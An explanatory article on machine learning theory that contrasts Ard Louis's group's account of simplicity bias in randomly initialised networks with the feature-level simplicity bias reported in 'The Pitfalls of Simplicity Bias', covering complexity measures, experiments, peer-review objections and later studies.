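# Two meanings of "simplicity bias" in neural networks: Ard Louis's and that of "The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias"

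## Background: how networks generalize and what "simple" can mean

In machine learning, simplicity bias is a neural network's tendency towards simple solutions over complex ones, and two research groups use the term for different findings. The Oxford physicist Ard Louis and his co-authors argue that a network with random parameters is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one, and that this helps explain why large networks do well on new data. They first made this argument in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reports that networks trained on datasets designed for the study relied only on the simplest predictive feature and ignored the others, which made them brittle.

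*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias* has Harshay Shah, then at Microsoft Research, as its first author. Rohin Shah of DeepMind is a different researcher, whose paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is about AI systems that competently pursue a goal their designers did not intend.

### Training and testing a network

A neural network takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output, such as the label "swan" or "bear". Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine which output it returns for each input. Its function is the full mapping from inputs to outputs, so two networks with different parameters compute the same function if they give the same label to every photograph.

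Training starts from random parameters and a set of labelled examples, the training set. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small batch of examples, calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss, makes a small change in that direction, and repeats with another batch. Large networks usually end up with few or no errors on the training set, but that alone is little evidence that they will label new examples correctly. As Valle Pérez and colleagues note, networks can also memorize images with randomly assigned labels, in not much more time than they take to learn the real labels, and nothing they learn from random labels helps them label new images.

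The goal is generalization, meaning accuracy on examples outside the training set. An in-distribution test uses a random part of the collected data that was held out of training, so the test pictures are statistically like the training pictures. An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as pictures from another place.

An example from the introduction of Shah and colleagues shows why the difference matters. A network has to tell white swans from bears. Colour and shape are both features, which are properties of the input that help to predict the label. A rule that uses only colour is right on most pictures but wrong on polar bears. A rule based on shape could be almost perfect, but it requires a more complex computation because it has to recover an outline from the pixels. If the collection contains hardly any polar bears, both rules score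 well on an in-distribution test. On pictures from the Arctic, however, the colour rule labels every bear a swan. Colour is then a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in other conditions. The colour rule is a shortcut, which is a rule based on a spurious feature that a network learns in place of the intended rule.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a task much like the hypothetical one with swans and bears. It had to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the position no longer matched the category, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had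 learned where the objects were and nothing useful about what they looked like.

### Why the training data leave the choice open

At least three rules fit the stars and moons: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No amount of testing on similar pictures can distinguish these rules. The same problem arises with the swans and bears if the training set contains only white swans and brown bears. If we reduce the photographs to two yes-or-no features, colour and shape, we can list every function that fits.

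| Rule | White swan (in training) | Brown bear (in training) | Polar bear | Black swan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | swan | bear | swan | bear |
| Go by shape | swan | bear | bear | swan |
| "Bear" only if brown and bear-shaped | swan | bear | swan | swan |
| "Swan" only if white and swan-shaped | swan | bear | bear | bear |

All four rules fit the training data perfectly, but they give conflicting answers for every animal outside it. For polar bears, two rules give one answer and two give the other, and the same is true for black swans. Picking one of the four rules at random would therefore work no better on the new animals than tossing a coin.

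Each further unlabelled input doubles the number of functions that fit. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, a later paper from Louis's group, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) worked with functions of seven yes-or-no variables, which have 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs. With the correct answer given for 64 of them, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) still fit. A learner that chose among these functions with equal probability scored no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, for the same reason as in the table's smaller example.

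Any learner that does better must therefore prefer some of the fitting functions to others before it sees the answers. This preference is called inductive bias, which Geirhos and colleagues define as all the assumptions built into a model, including its architecture. Rohin Shah and colleagues also start from the idea that two parameter settings can both do well in training but differ afterwards. In their account, which one training produces depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random starting values.

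No inductive bias helps on every problem. Mingard and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all learners do equally badly on average across all possible target functions. A preference for simple functions helps when the true function is simple, or at least simpler than most of the alternatives. It would do harm in the Arctic, where the simpler rule is wrong. Whether the preference helps therefore depends largely on what "simple" means.

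### Kolmogorov complexity

The most general definition comes from computer science. Compare two strings of thirty bits:

`010101010101010101010101010101`

`110001010110100010111011101010`

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A short program can produce the first string by printing "01" fifteen times. The second string, an example from *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content* (2017), has no obvious pattern, and the natural way to produce it is to write it out in full inside the program.

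That length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that a program in one language will run in another if it is preceded by a translator, whose length doesn't depend on the string. For thirty-bit strings, the translator can easily be longer than the difference between the two program lengths, so the pair above is only an illustration. For long strings, the constant is negligible. A row of ten thousand 1s needs only a short loop and the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits to write down, whereas a typical random string of that length needs about ten thousand bits.

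Simple strings are also very rare, because there are few short programs to generate them. Grünwald and Vitányi calculate that fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. This matters for Louis's claim because a function can be written as a string. If we list all possible inputs in a fixed order and write down the output for each, a function of seven yes-or-no inputs becomes a string of 128 bits. The function that always answers "swan" is 128 identical bits. Most functions look like the result of 128 coin tosses, so a learner without a bias will nearly always learn one of those.

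No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so in practice researchers compress the string with an algorithm such as the one behind gzip and use the compressed length as an estimate. Louis's group mostly uses a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of patterns as it reads through a string. More repetitive strings produce smaller dictionaries. The estimate can be much too high. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but a compressor detects no pattern in them. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) address this by assumption, restricting their theory to systems that do not produce many such outputs.

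### Rival measures of "simple"

Compressibility is only one way to define simplicity. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists more than six definitions from the literature on neural networks and concludes that there is no consensus.

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in a decision boundary, the line or surface where a classifier's answer changes from one label to the other. The fewer pieces needed to reach the best accuracy a feature allows, the simpler the feature. Paren's objection that this measure is hard to apply outside toy datasets is fair, since nobody knows how many straight pieces are needed to separate the outline of a swan from that of a bear.

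Other measures of simplicity use frequency. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluated untrained networks on a regular grid of inputs and broke each resulting function down into waves of different frequencies. A function counts as simple if low frequencies dominate, which means its output changes slowly as the input changes.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, also use frequency, but apply it to the image itself, where gradual shading is low-frequency and fine detail is high-frequency. Their measure divides a network's sensitivity to shading by its sensitivity to detail. They tested it on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, after replacing one of its components with smoother versions that should strengthen the bias. In one version of the model, the ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42 as the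 component became smoother, while an older measure, based on how much the output changes along a path between two images, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. Chang and colleagues prefer their measure because it moves in the expected direction, which supports it only if smoother components do strengthen the bias.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how easily features can be decoded from a network before training. They ran images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour through networks with random parameters, and fitted a linear decoder to the internal activity. Colour was the easiest to decode (perfectly so at one stage of the network), then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. Afterwards colour was almost perfectly decodable and shape much less so, in some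 layers less than before training. This suggests that a network would learn the colour rule for the swans and bears. By this measure, simplicity also depends on the network, since a different architecture might make a different feature easy to decode.

The choice of measure often seems to matter little. Teney and colleagues compared frequency, compressibility and a third measure based on polynomials, and found them closely correlated across random networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that several measures rise and fall together, though some capture regularities that others don't, and they leave open which one best captures real-world regularities. Paren expects high correlations in practice, except for carefully constructed functions, because each measure reflects how much information it takes to describe a function.

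Paren's own test function, parity, is an example of the exception. It takes half of the input bits and outputs whether the number of 1s among them is odd. A program that computes it is very short compared with the full table of outputs, so the function is simple in Kolmogorov's sense. But flipping any one of the chosen bits flips the output, so the function is complex by the frequency measure, and it is very hard for networks to learn when there are many bits. Because of functions like this, a result about "simple" functions under one definition may not hold under another.

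The measures also differ in whether they apply to a whole function or a single feature, and this difference is probably the more important one for comparing Louis with Shah. Compressibility and the frequency measure of Teney and colleagues apply to a whole function, while Shah's count of straight pieces and the decoding test apply to a single feature. Colour may be a simple feature, but a rule that classifies pictures by colour, with a long list of memorized exceptions, is a complicated function.

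### How the term came to have two meanings

Louis's group used the term "simplicity bias" first. In February 2018, Dingle and colleagues gave that name to a pattern in many systems that turn inputs into outputs, such as the folding of RNA molecules, and Valle Pérez and colleagues extended it to neural networks later that year. In 2020, Shah and colleagues defined simplicity bias as a tendency of SGD and similar training procedures to find simple models. They cited the paper by Valle Pérez and colleagues as one of their sources for this bias, although it argues that SGD does not appear to be the fundamental source of generalization.

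Papers still mix up the two meanings. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) cites both groups for a single tendency, which it attributes to learning algorithms such as SGD. Chang and colleagues also cite both groups, but describe a preference that networks have even before training.

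## Louis's sense: random networks favour simple functions

### The puzzle

A large network usually has far more parameters than training examples. Classical learning theory predicts that such a model will overfit, fitting accidental details of its training set and doing badly on new data. The theory's guarantees weaken as the number of functions a model can learn grows, and the experiments with random labels showed that large networks can learn almost any labelling of their training images. Yet the same networks do well on new images when trained with real labels. The statistician Leo Breiman asked in 1995 why heavily parameterized networks don't overfit, and Mingard and colleagues say the question still has no agreed answer.

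Valle Pérez and colleagues doubt that the training method is the main reason networks generalize, because networks also generalize well under other methods. Plain gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step instead of random batches, comes within a few percent of SGD. That difference matters to engineers, but Louis's group wants to know why networks generalize at all, and they look for the answer in the network before training.

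### Drawing functions at random

Suppose we fix a network's architecture, draw every parameter at random (from a bell curve, for example), and record which function the network computes. We then do this again many times. The prior P(f) is the probability that a draw produces the function f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here θ is a full set of parameters, p(θ) is the distribution we draw it from, and N(θ) is the function the network computes with those parameters. The term 1[N(θ) = f] equals 1 if that function is f and 0 if it isn't. P(f) is therefore the share of parameter space, weighted by p, on which the network computes f.

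Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to networks a bound that Dingle and colleagues had derived for a much wider class of systems:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, such as its compressed length. The constants a and b depend on the architecture but not on f. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

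The bound is modelled on the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974. If a computer runs programs written by tossing coins, any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so outputs with short programs appear often and outputs without them appear rarely. According to the theorem, the probability of an output is 2^(−K), up to a constant factor, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity. A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The version by Dingle and colleagues requires that the rule turning inputs into outputs is simple and that many inputs give the same output. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that networks meet these conditions when the parameters are treated as the input and the function as the output.

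This argument does not prove that networks are biased, because a network that produced every function equally often would also satisfy the bound. As Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, the theory predicts only what form a bias will take if there is one, so they had to measure whether networks are biased.

They used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons, and sampled its parameters up to ten billion times. All the high-probability functions had low complexity. The probabilities closely followed a curve on which the second most common function is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on. On this curve, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely. Most of the curve's 39 orders of magnitude are extrapolated, because ten billion samples are too few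 to measure probabilities much below one in ten billion.

For a larger network, they took 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs that have a nearby input with a different label. Labellings with a lower ratio were again more probable.

### How a biased prior could help

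A strong prior is useful if it favours functions that fit the data. Let P(S) be the probability that a randomly drawn network gets every label in the training set S right. A theorem from learning theory, which Valle Pérez and colleagues adapted, limits the expected error ε on new data when there are m training examples:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. Suppose there are 10,000 examples with two possible labels, and δ is 0.05. If all functions were equally likely, P(S) would be 2^(−10,000), and the limit on the error would be about 50%, which is no better than guessing. If the prior raised P(S) to e^(−1,000), which is still tiny, the limit would drop to just under 10%.

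The theorem applies to new data from the same source as the training data, and to a learner that chooses among the functions that fit the training data with probability proportional to P(f). Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assumed that SGD roughly does this, and presented some evidence for it. But they had no good way to vary the bias, so, as Mingard and colleagues later said, some other property of the networks could have been responsible for their good performance.

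### Turning the bias down

In their 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues vary the bias by changing the activation function, the formula that each neuron applies to its total input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. With ReLU, the size of the random weights hardly affects the bias. Another choice, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. In deep tanh networks, large weights produce what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Functions that react to small differences tend to be complex, so the bias towards simple functions weakens.

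Mingard and colleagues again used functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, this time with networks of ten layers of 40 neurons. They drew the weights from a bell curve with standard deviation σw, which they varied from 1 to 8. They chose target functions of different complexity, trained the networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. For each target, they repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points.

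On simple targets, the networks with σw = 8 did significantly worse than those with σw = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly, so weakening the bias did little harm there. With σw = 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the networks with σw = 8 typically learned functions more complex than the target.

Mingard and colleagues also tested the puzzle about large networks directly by capping complexity and discarding every function above the cap. When they raised the cap beyond the target's complexity, the error of a learner with no bias grew steadily, as classical theory predicts. The error of the σw = 1 network hardly changed, because it rarely produced any of the many additional complex functions that the higher cap allowed.

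### Why a strong bias can still be too weak

Surprisingly, the σw = 8 network is still strongly biased towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. But this bias is too weak to offset the much larger number of complex functions. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so if each has a probability near 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution like this for σw = 1.

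Suppose instead that the prior falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K). The table compares the two cases, with the weight at K = 0 set to 1.

| Complexity K | Number of functions | Total weight if each has 2^(−K) | Total weight if each has 2^(−0.9K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 2 |
| 50 | 2⁵⁰ | 1 | 32 |
| 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 1,024 |

In the last column, a single function at K = 100 is 2⁹⁰ times less likely than the one at K = 0, but all the functions at K = 100 together are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as the one at K = 0. So a random draw will usually give a complex function, even though each simple function is far more likely than any complex one.

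Louis's result that simple functions are more probable applies to individual functions. It doesn't imply that a random network will probably compute a simple function, because there are many more complex functions than simple ones. Even if their greater number exactly offsets their lower individual probabilities, a random network is about as likely to compute a function of high complexity as one of low complexity.

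With two possible labels, each training example rules out about half of the complex functions that fitted the earlier examples only by luck. After 64 examples, about 2^(K−64) of the 2^K functions at complexity K remain, and with a prior of 2^(−K) their total weight is about 2^(−64) at each level of complexity. A target of complexity 20 has a weight of 2^(−20), far more than all the lucky fits combined. By the same arithmetic, about ten more examples would make up for the factor of 1,024 in the table. Mingard and colleagues warn that a prior even slightly weaker than 2^(−K) makes learning much harder. That warning seems too strong for functions this small, but the disadvantage doubles with every ten bits of complexity and would reach 2^100 at K = 1,000.

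Changing σw also changes where training starts, so the comparison between networks doesn't completely isolate the effect of the prior. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict the results of training from the prior alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on 10% of inputs, its chance of fitting 64 examples is about one in 850. For each level of complexity, they calculated this probability for the most accurate functions they could find and multiplied it by the prior probability of that complexity. The predictions matched the main trends in what SGD learned, for both values of σw and several sizes of training set. This agreement is better evidence for the prior's effect than the difference in test scores.

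They also looked for this pattern in two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits). Raising σw or adding layers made tanh networks generalize worse on both. On MNIST, it also made random networks more likely to compute complex functions. When they replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the more strongly biased network had less of an advantage. These networks are too large for the full calculation, so the evidence for the same mechanism is that they behave like the small ones.

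### From random sampling to training

Large networks are trained with SGD rather than by drawing random parameters until one set fits the data, so the prior can explain real networks only if SGD favours the same functions as random sampling would. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this by comparing two probabilities for each function. The first is the posterior, the probability that a random network computes the function given that it fits the training data. This equals P(f)/P(S) for functions that fit the data exactly and zero for the rest. The second is the probability that SGD ends at that function from a random initialisation.

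In the main experiment, a network learned to tell odd from even digits in 10,000 MNIST images. The researchers identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions that fit the training set. They trained the network a million times and counted how often each function appeared. Random sampling would have taken far too long, so they estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a model that describes infinitely wide random networks exactly.

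The two sets of probabilities agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and each function's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten between them. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Agreement was similar, though sometimes looser, for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for several variants of SGD.

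Their explanation is informal. If one function occupies a far larger region of parameter space than another, a search that moves downhill from a random point is more likely to reach the function with the larger region. They compare this to evolution, in which natural selection tends to first encounter the RNA shapes that many genetic sequences produce.

The agreement has several limits:

- All the tasks had only two classes, and the test sets had 50 or 100 items. With larger test sets, the same function would almost never appear twice.
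- The researchers could not measure how often SGD finds functions with many errors, because it finds them too rarely.
- They report that each image has its own chance of being misclassified, largely independent of the others. Much of the agreement may therefore mean only that both methods make mistakes on the same few difficult images.
- When they randomized 20% of the training labels, the error was 13.4% after training but 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the posterior but only 24.3% of what training produced.

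Training settings also matter. With one variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order, which is reasonable when the probabilities being compared span many orders of magnitude, but more than doubling the error is a large difference for someone who needs a reliable classifier.

### Objections

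The strongest criticism of the 2025 paper's realism came from a referee who called a network with seven yes-or-no inputs "extremely unrealistic" and never accepted the paper, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Communications* published with it. Louis's group compared their network to the Ising model, a drastically simplified model of a magnet that physicists use because it keeps the behaviour they want to explain. Their small network can express all 2¹²⁸ functions of its inputs and can easily overfit, so it already presents the puzzle. They also cited calculations for infinitely wide networks and added a test with 128 yes-or-no inputs. In that test, an ordinary network again generalized on simple functions but not on complex ones, and one with slightly larger σw didn't generalize at all.

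This is a good defence of studying the puzzle in small networks. It doesn't show that the same bias explains the largest systems, and Louis's group doesn't claim that it does. They write in the published paper that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that training adds.

Another referee asked whether the puzzle was still open, since existing theory can calculate how well very wide networks generalize. The authors replied that those calculations show that a network generalizes when its built-in biases match the task, but don't explain why the biases match. The referee accepted this and recommended publication.

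There is also a philosophical objection to that match. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, discusses the link that the 2025 paper suggested to Solomonoff's theory, an idealized prediction method that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Any prediction method that a computer can run favours whatever some compression scheme makes short, so we learn little from calling a method biased towards simplicity until we know which scheme it is. Sterkenburg finds the results on networks interesting, but thinks that identifying the bias "can only be a starting point" for asking which kinds of data it suits. This seems right, and it counts against the broader ideas associated with "Occam's razor" more than against the measurements. Louis's group also accepts that simplicity helps only if the data are simple, and cites evidence that this is true of MNIST, whose images have 784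 pixels but vary in only about 15 independent ways.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for data that the bias doesn't suit. Instead of choosing an activation function, they let an algorithm design one for each task, keeping whatever shape gave the best results on held-out data. For image classification, the new functions hardly improved on ReLU, and some closely resembled a smoothed version of it that is already in wide use. Other tasks gave different results:

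- On 16 datasets in table form, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. The new activation functions closed the gap.
- When networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the new functions improved accuracy, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions.
- On 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, a single activation function designed for the whole set reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

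Teney and colleagues accept that the bias works well on average, so this doesn't refute Louis. But it suggests that ReLU succeeds on images partly because researchers refined their networks largely on image tasks. Chang and colleagues found that the best strength of the bias varies even among image tasks.

Teney and colleagues also trained networks on pictures that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. They then randomized one half at a time. The ReLU network had relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A network with a different activation function relied more on the photograph, although after enough training it too relied mainly on the digit.

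Louis's group tested generalization only in-distribution in its 2018, 2020 and 2025 papers. The test items are either yes-or-no inputs left out of training or other items from the same dataset, and the 2025 paper defines its problem as learning from one sample and predicting another from the same source. The colour rule for swans and bears could pass any in-distribution test.

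## Shah's sense: trained networks use only the simplest feature

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they controlled which features predict the label and how complex each one is, because nobody can fully determine either for real photographs. They wanted to resolve a conflict between theory and practice. Earlier proofs for linear networks had shown that SGD finds the boundary with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. A large margin should make a classifier robust, because a small change to an input won't carry it across the boundary. Yet real networks often change their answers after tiny changes to an image.

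### Datasets with features of known complexity

Each example in the synthetic datasets is a list of 50 numbers with a positive or negative label, and each number is a feature. In the simplest kind of feature, a linear one, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a "slab" feature, the two classes alternate along the number line. A 3-slab feature has the negatives in the middle and the positives on both sides, so separating them takes two cuts. A 5-slab feature takes four cuts and a 7-slab takes six. These cuts are the straight pieces that Shah and colleagues count to measure simplicity.

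The main dataset has one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, and any one of the 50 is enough to classify every example correctly. Another dataset has one 5-slab feature and 49 7-slab features, which tests whether networks favour linear features in particular or whichever feature is simplest. In an image dataset, each picture has an MNIST digit (the simple feature) on top of a CIFAR-10 photograph (the complex feature). A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck.

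To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues shuffle one feature's values among the test examples and leave everything else in place, so that the feature no longer carries information about the label. If the network then does no better than chance, it was relying on that feature alone, and if its outputs stay the same, it was ignoring the feature. They check the network's numerical scores as well as its predicted labels, because the scores would reveal even a weak dependence.

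### A proof for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified dataset with d coordinates. The first coordinate is linear, with value +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The second is a 3-slab feature, which is 0 for negative examples and randomly +1 or −1 for positive ones. The rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and starts from small random weights.

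According to the theorem, a fixed number of training steps almost always produces a network that makes very few errors on new data. Its weights on the linear coordinate are about √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, which have barely changed from their starting values. With d = 10,000 coordinates, the ratio is about 100. The result holds even when the gap between the classes is much narrower along the linear coordinate than along the slab coordinate.

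The first training step shows where the √d comes from. Each weight moves in proportion to the average of the label times the coordinate, taken over the examples that activate its neuron. For the linear coordinate this product is always +1, so every example pushes the weight in the same direction. For the slab coordinate, negative examples contribute nothing, and positive examples contribute +1 and −1 almost equally often. These would cancel exactly if the slab coordinate didn't affect whether the neuron is active. It does slightly, but the many noise coordinates matter far more, so only about 1/√d of the push remains. The slab feature predicts the label perfectly, but a neuron can't use it until the neuron responds differently to the two sides.

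The theorem covers only a short period of training in which only the hidden layer's weights change. The evidence for deeper networks and longer training is experimental.

### What the trained networks used

The table gives the results of shuffling as AUC scores, which measure how well a network's outputs separate positive from negative examples. A score of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Dataset | Simplest feature | Other features | AUC with simplest feature shuffled | AUC with all others shuffled |
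|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and 5-slabs | Linear | 49 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab and 7-slabs | 5-slab | 49 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit and photograph | Digit | Photograph | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

The synthetic results cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The image results cover four well-known image classifiers and three pairings of digits with photographs. The photographs were not too hard to learn, since one of the classifiers, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. Networks also learned the slab features in the synthetic data perfectly once the researchers removed the simple feature.

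A network with 2,000 hidden neurons still relied on the linear feature alone, even with 249 complex features available. The result was the same with four activation functions, three training methods and two common ways of discouraging overfitting. Multiplying the initial weights by anything from 0.1 to 10 had no effect either. However, this test used a single hidden layer, whereas Louis's group weakened the bias with large initial weights in ten-layer networks.

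The scores barely changed when the complex features were shuffled, so a network was about as confident when a zero appeared above a mismatched photograph of a truck. This is a problem for methods that detect unusual inputs by looking for a drop in confidence.

### Small perturbations and two attempted cures

A classifier that averaged all 50 features would be hard to fool, because an attacker would have to change many of them at once. The size of the change needed would grow with the square root of the number of features, whereas for a network that uses only one feature, it stays the same however many are available.

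Shah and colleagues tested this with universal adversarial perturbations, single small changes that spoil a network's predictions when added to any input. Nearly all of the perturbations' size was concentrated on the simplest feature: 99.6% on the linear feature in the first dataset, 99.9% on the 5-slab feature in the second, and 99.3% on the digit in the images. On the synthetic data, the different kinds of network had essentially the same weakness, which could help explain why a perturbation designed for one network often works on another.

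Two standard remedies did not solve the problem. An ensemble, which combines the outputs of several independently trained networks, helped a little but still used none of the complex features. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs, enlarged the margin by combining several simple features, but the networks still didn't learn the complex ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles help in practice by pooling simple, noisy features such as colour and texture, not by learning shape.

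### When the simplest feature is less accurate

In the experiments so far, ignoring the complex features doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary test data, because the simple feature alone predicts every label. Shah and colleagues also tested a linear feature that was uninformative for 10% of examples. A classifier that uses only this feature gets half of those examples right by chance, so its best possible accuracy is 95%. The other features were 7-slabs, each of which allowed 100% accuracy.

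"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias" trained six networks with one or two layers of 100 to 300 neurons, and searched over four training settings for the best results. Training accuracy ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, but test accuracy was only 94.0% to 94.9%. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance. Without the linear feature in the data, the same kinds of network reached 100% test accuracy, so adding a simple but less reliable feature made them less accurate.

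The linear feature can account for only 95% of the training labels. To reach their training accuracy, the networks must have fitted another three to five per cent in some other way, presumably by memorizing individual examples, since the gain vanished on the test set. They evidently had the capacity to fit more than the linear rule, but they used it to fit the exceptions instead of learning a slab feature that would have classified those examples correctly too.

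### From constructed data to real data

Shah and colleagues demonstrated this extreme reliance on one feature only on data they constructed, and they conjecture that it extends to other datasets. To connect it with real failures, they must also assume that real spurious features are the simple ones, which they present as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible for the colour of a swan or the background of a photograph, but none of their experiments tests it.

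In their published reviews, two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Shah and colleagues objected to overclaiming. One thought the paper used the word "explains" too freely about failures on real data. The other pointed out that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, one can always construct a dataset on which a biased learner fails, and asked whether MNIST is really simpler than CIFAR-10 or only seems so. The no-free-lunch theorems don't predict that a network will ignore 249 perfect features in favour of one, so the finding is more informative than the reviewer suggested. But the reviewer was right that its relevance to ordinary datasets needed separate evidence.

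A third reviewer, who supported publication, asked whether the cause might be cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, rather than SGD, since earlier work had found that a modified loss encouraged networks to learn more than the simplest solution. Cross-entropy approaches zero as a network becomes confident of the correct labels. Once one feature is enough for that, little loss remains to drive the network to learn a second.

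Cross-entropy can't be the whole cause, because the theorem uses the hinge loss. But the hinge loss also stops driving learning once the network classifies the examples correctly by a sufficient margin, so one can still object that neither loss rewards a network for learning a redundant feature. The noisy case is harder to explain this way, because the simple feature left errors to correct and the networks still didn't learn the slabs.

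The activation function can matter too, as Teney's group found with similar pictures of digits and photographs.

### Later tests

According to Paren's summary, Morwani and colleagues (2023) later defined simple features in another way, by low-dimensional projections of the input. The network's answer then depends on only a few directions in input space. This definition fits the finding that networks use one feature out of 50, but it doesn't explain which one they use, because a single slab feature also lies along one direction.

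Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared gradient descent with Muon, a recent alternative to SGD that has spread quickly because it trains networks faster. In simplified linear networks, gradient descent learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate. Muon therefore lacks this form of simplicity bias.

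They trained image classifiers on MNIST digits with one added pixel, whose position also indicated the label, and then tested the classifiers on digits without the pixel. SGD concentrated on whichever feature was stronger. It therefore did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, because it relied mainly on the digit, and worse when the pixel was bright, because it relied mainly on the pixel.

This comparison uses each network's best accuracy at any point in training, but an engineer who didn't know about the pixel wouldn't know to stop there. Still, the result shows a gap in how Shah and colleagues measure simplicity, which is by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs. Making the pixel brighter doesn't change that count, but it changed which training method was safer. How strongly a feature appears in the input evidently matters as well as how simple it is.

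In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues found a clearer benefit of the bias. They trained a linear network to translate four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 format combinations. With SGD, the network learned the structure common to all the combinations and translated the other 35 correctly. With the simplified Muon, it memorized the 14 combinations and generalized poorly to the rest.

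Paren (October 2026) compared Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are fully connected networks. The features were parities, which are harder to learn when they involve more bits. Paren could set how often each feature matched the label, independently of the others. Transformers were more robust to noisy labels, while MLPs tended to memorize the noise. But Transformers were worse at learning complex features, and additional data helped them less.

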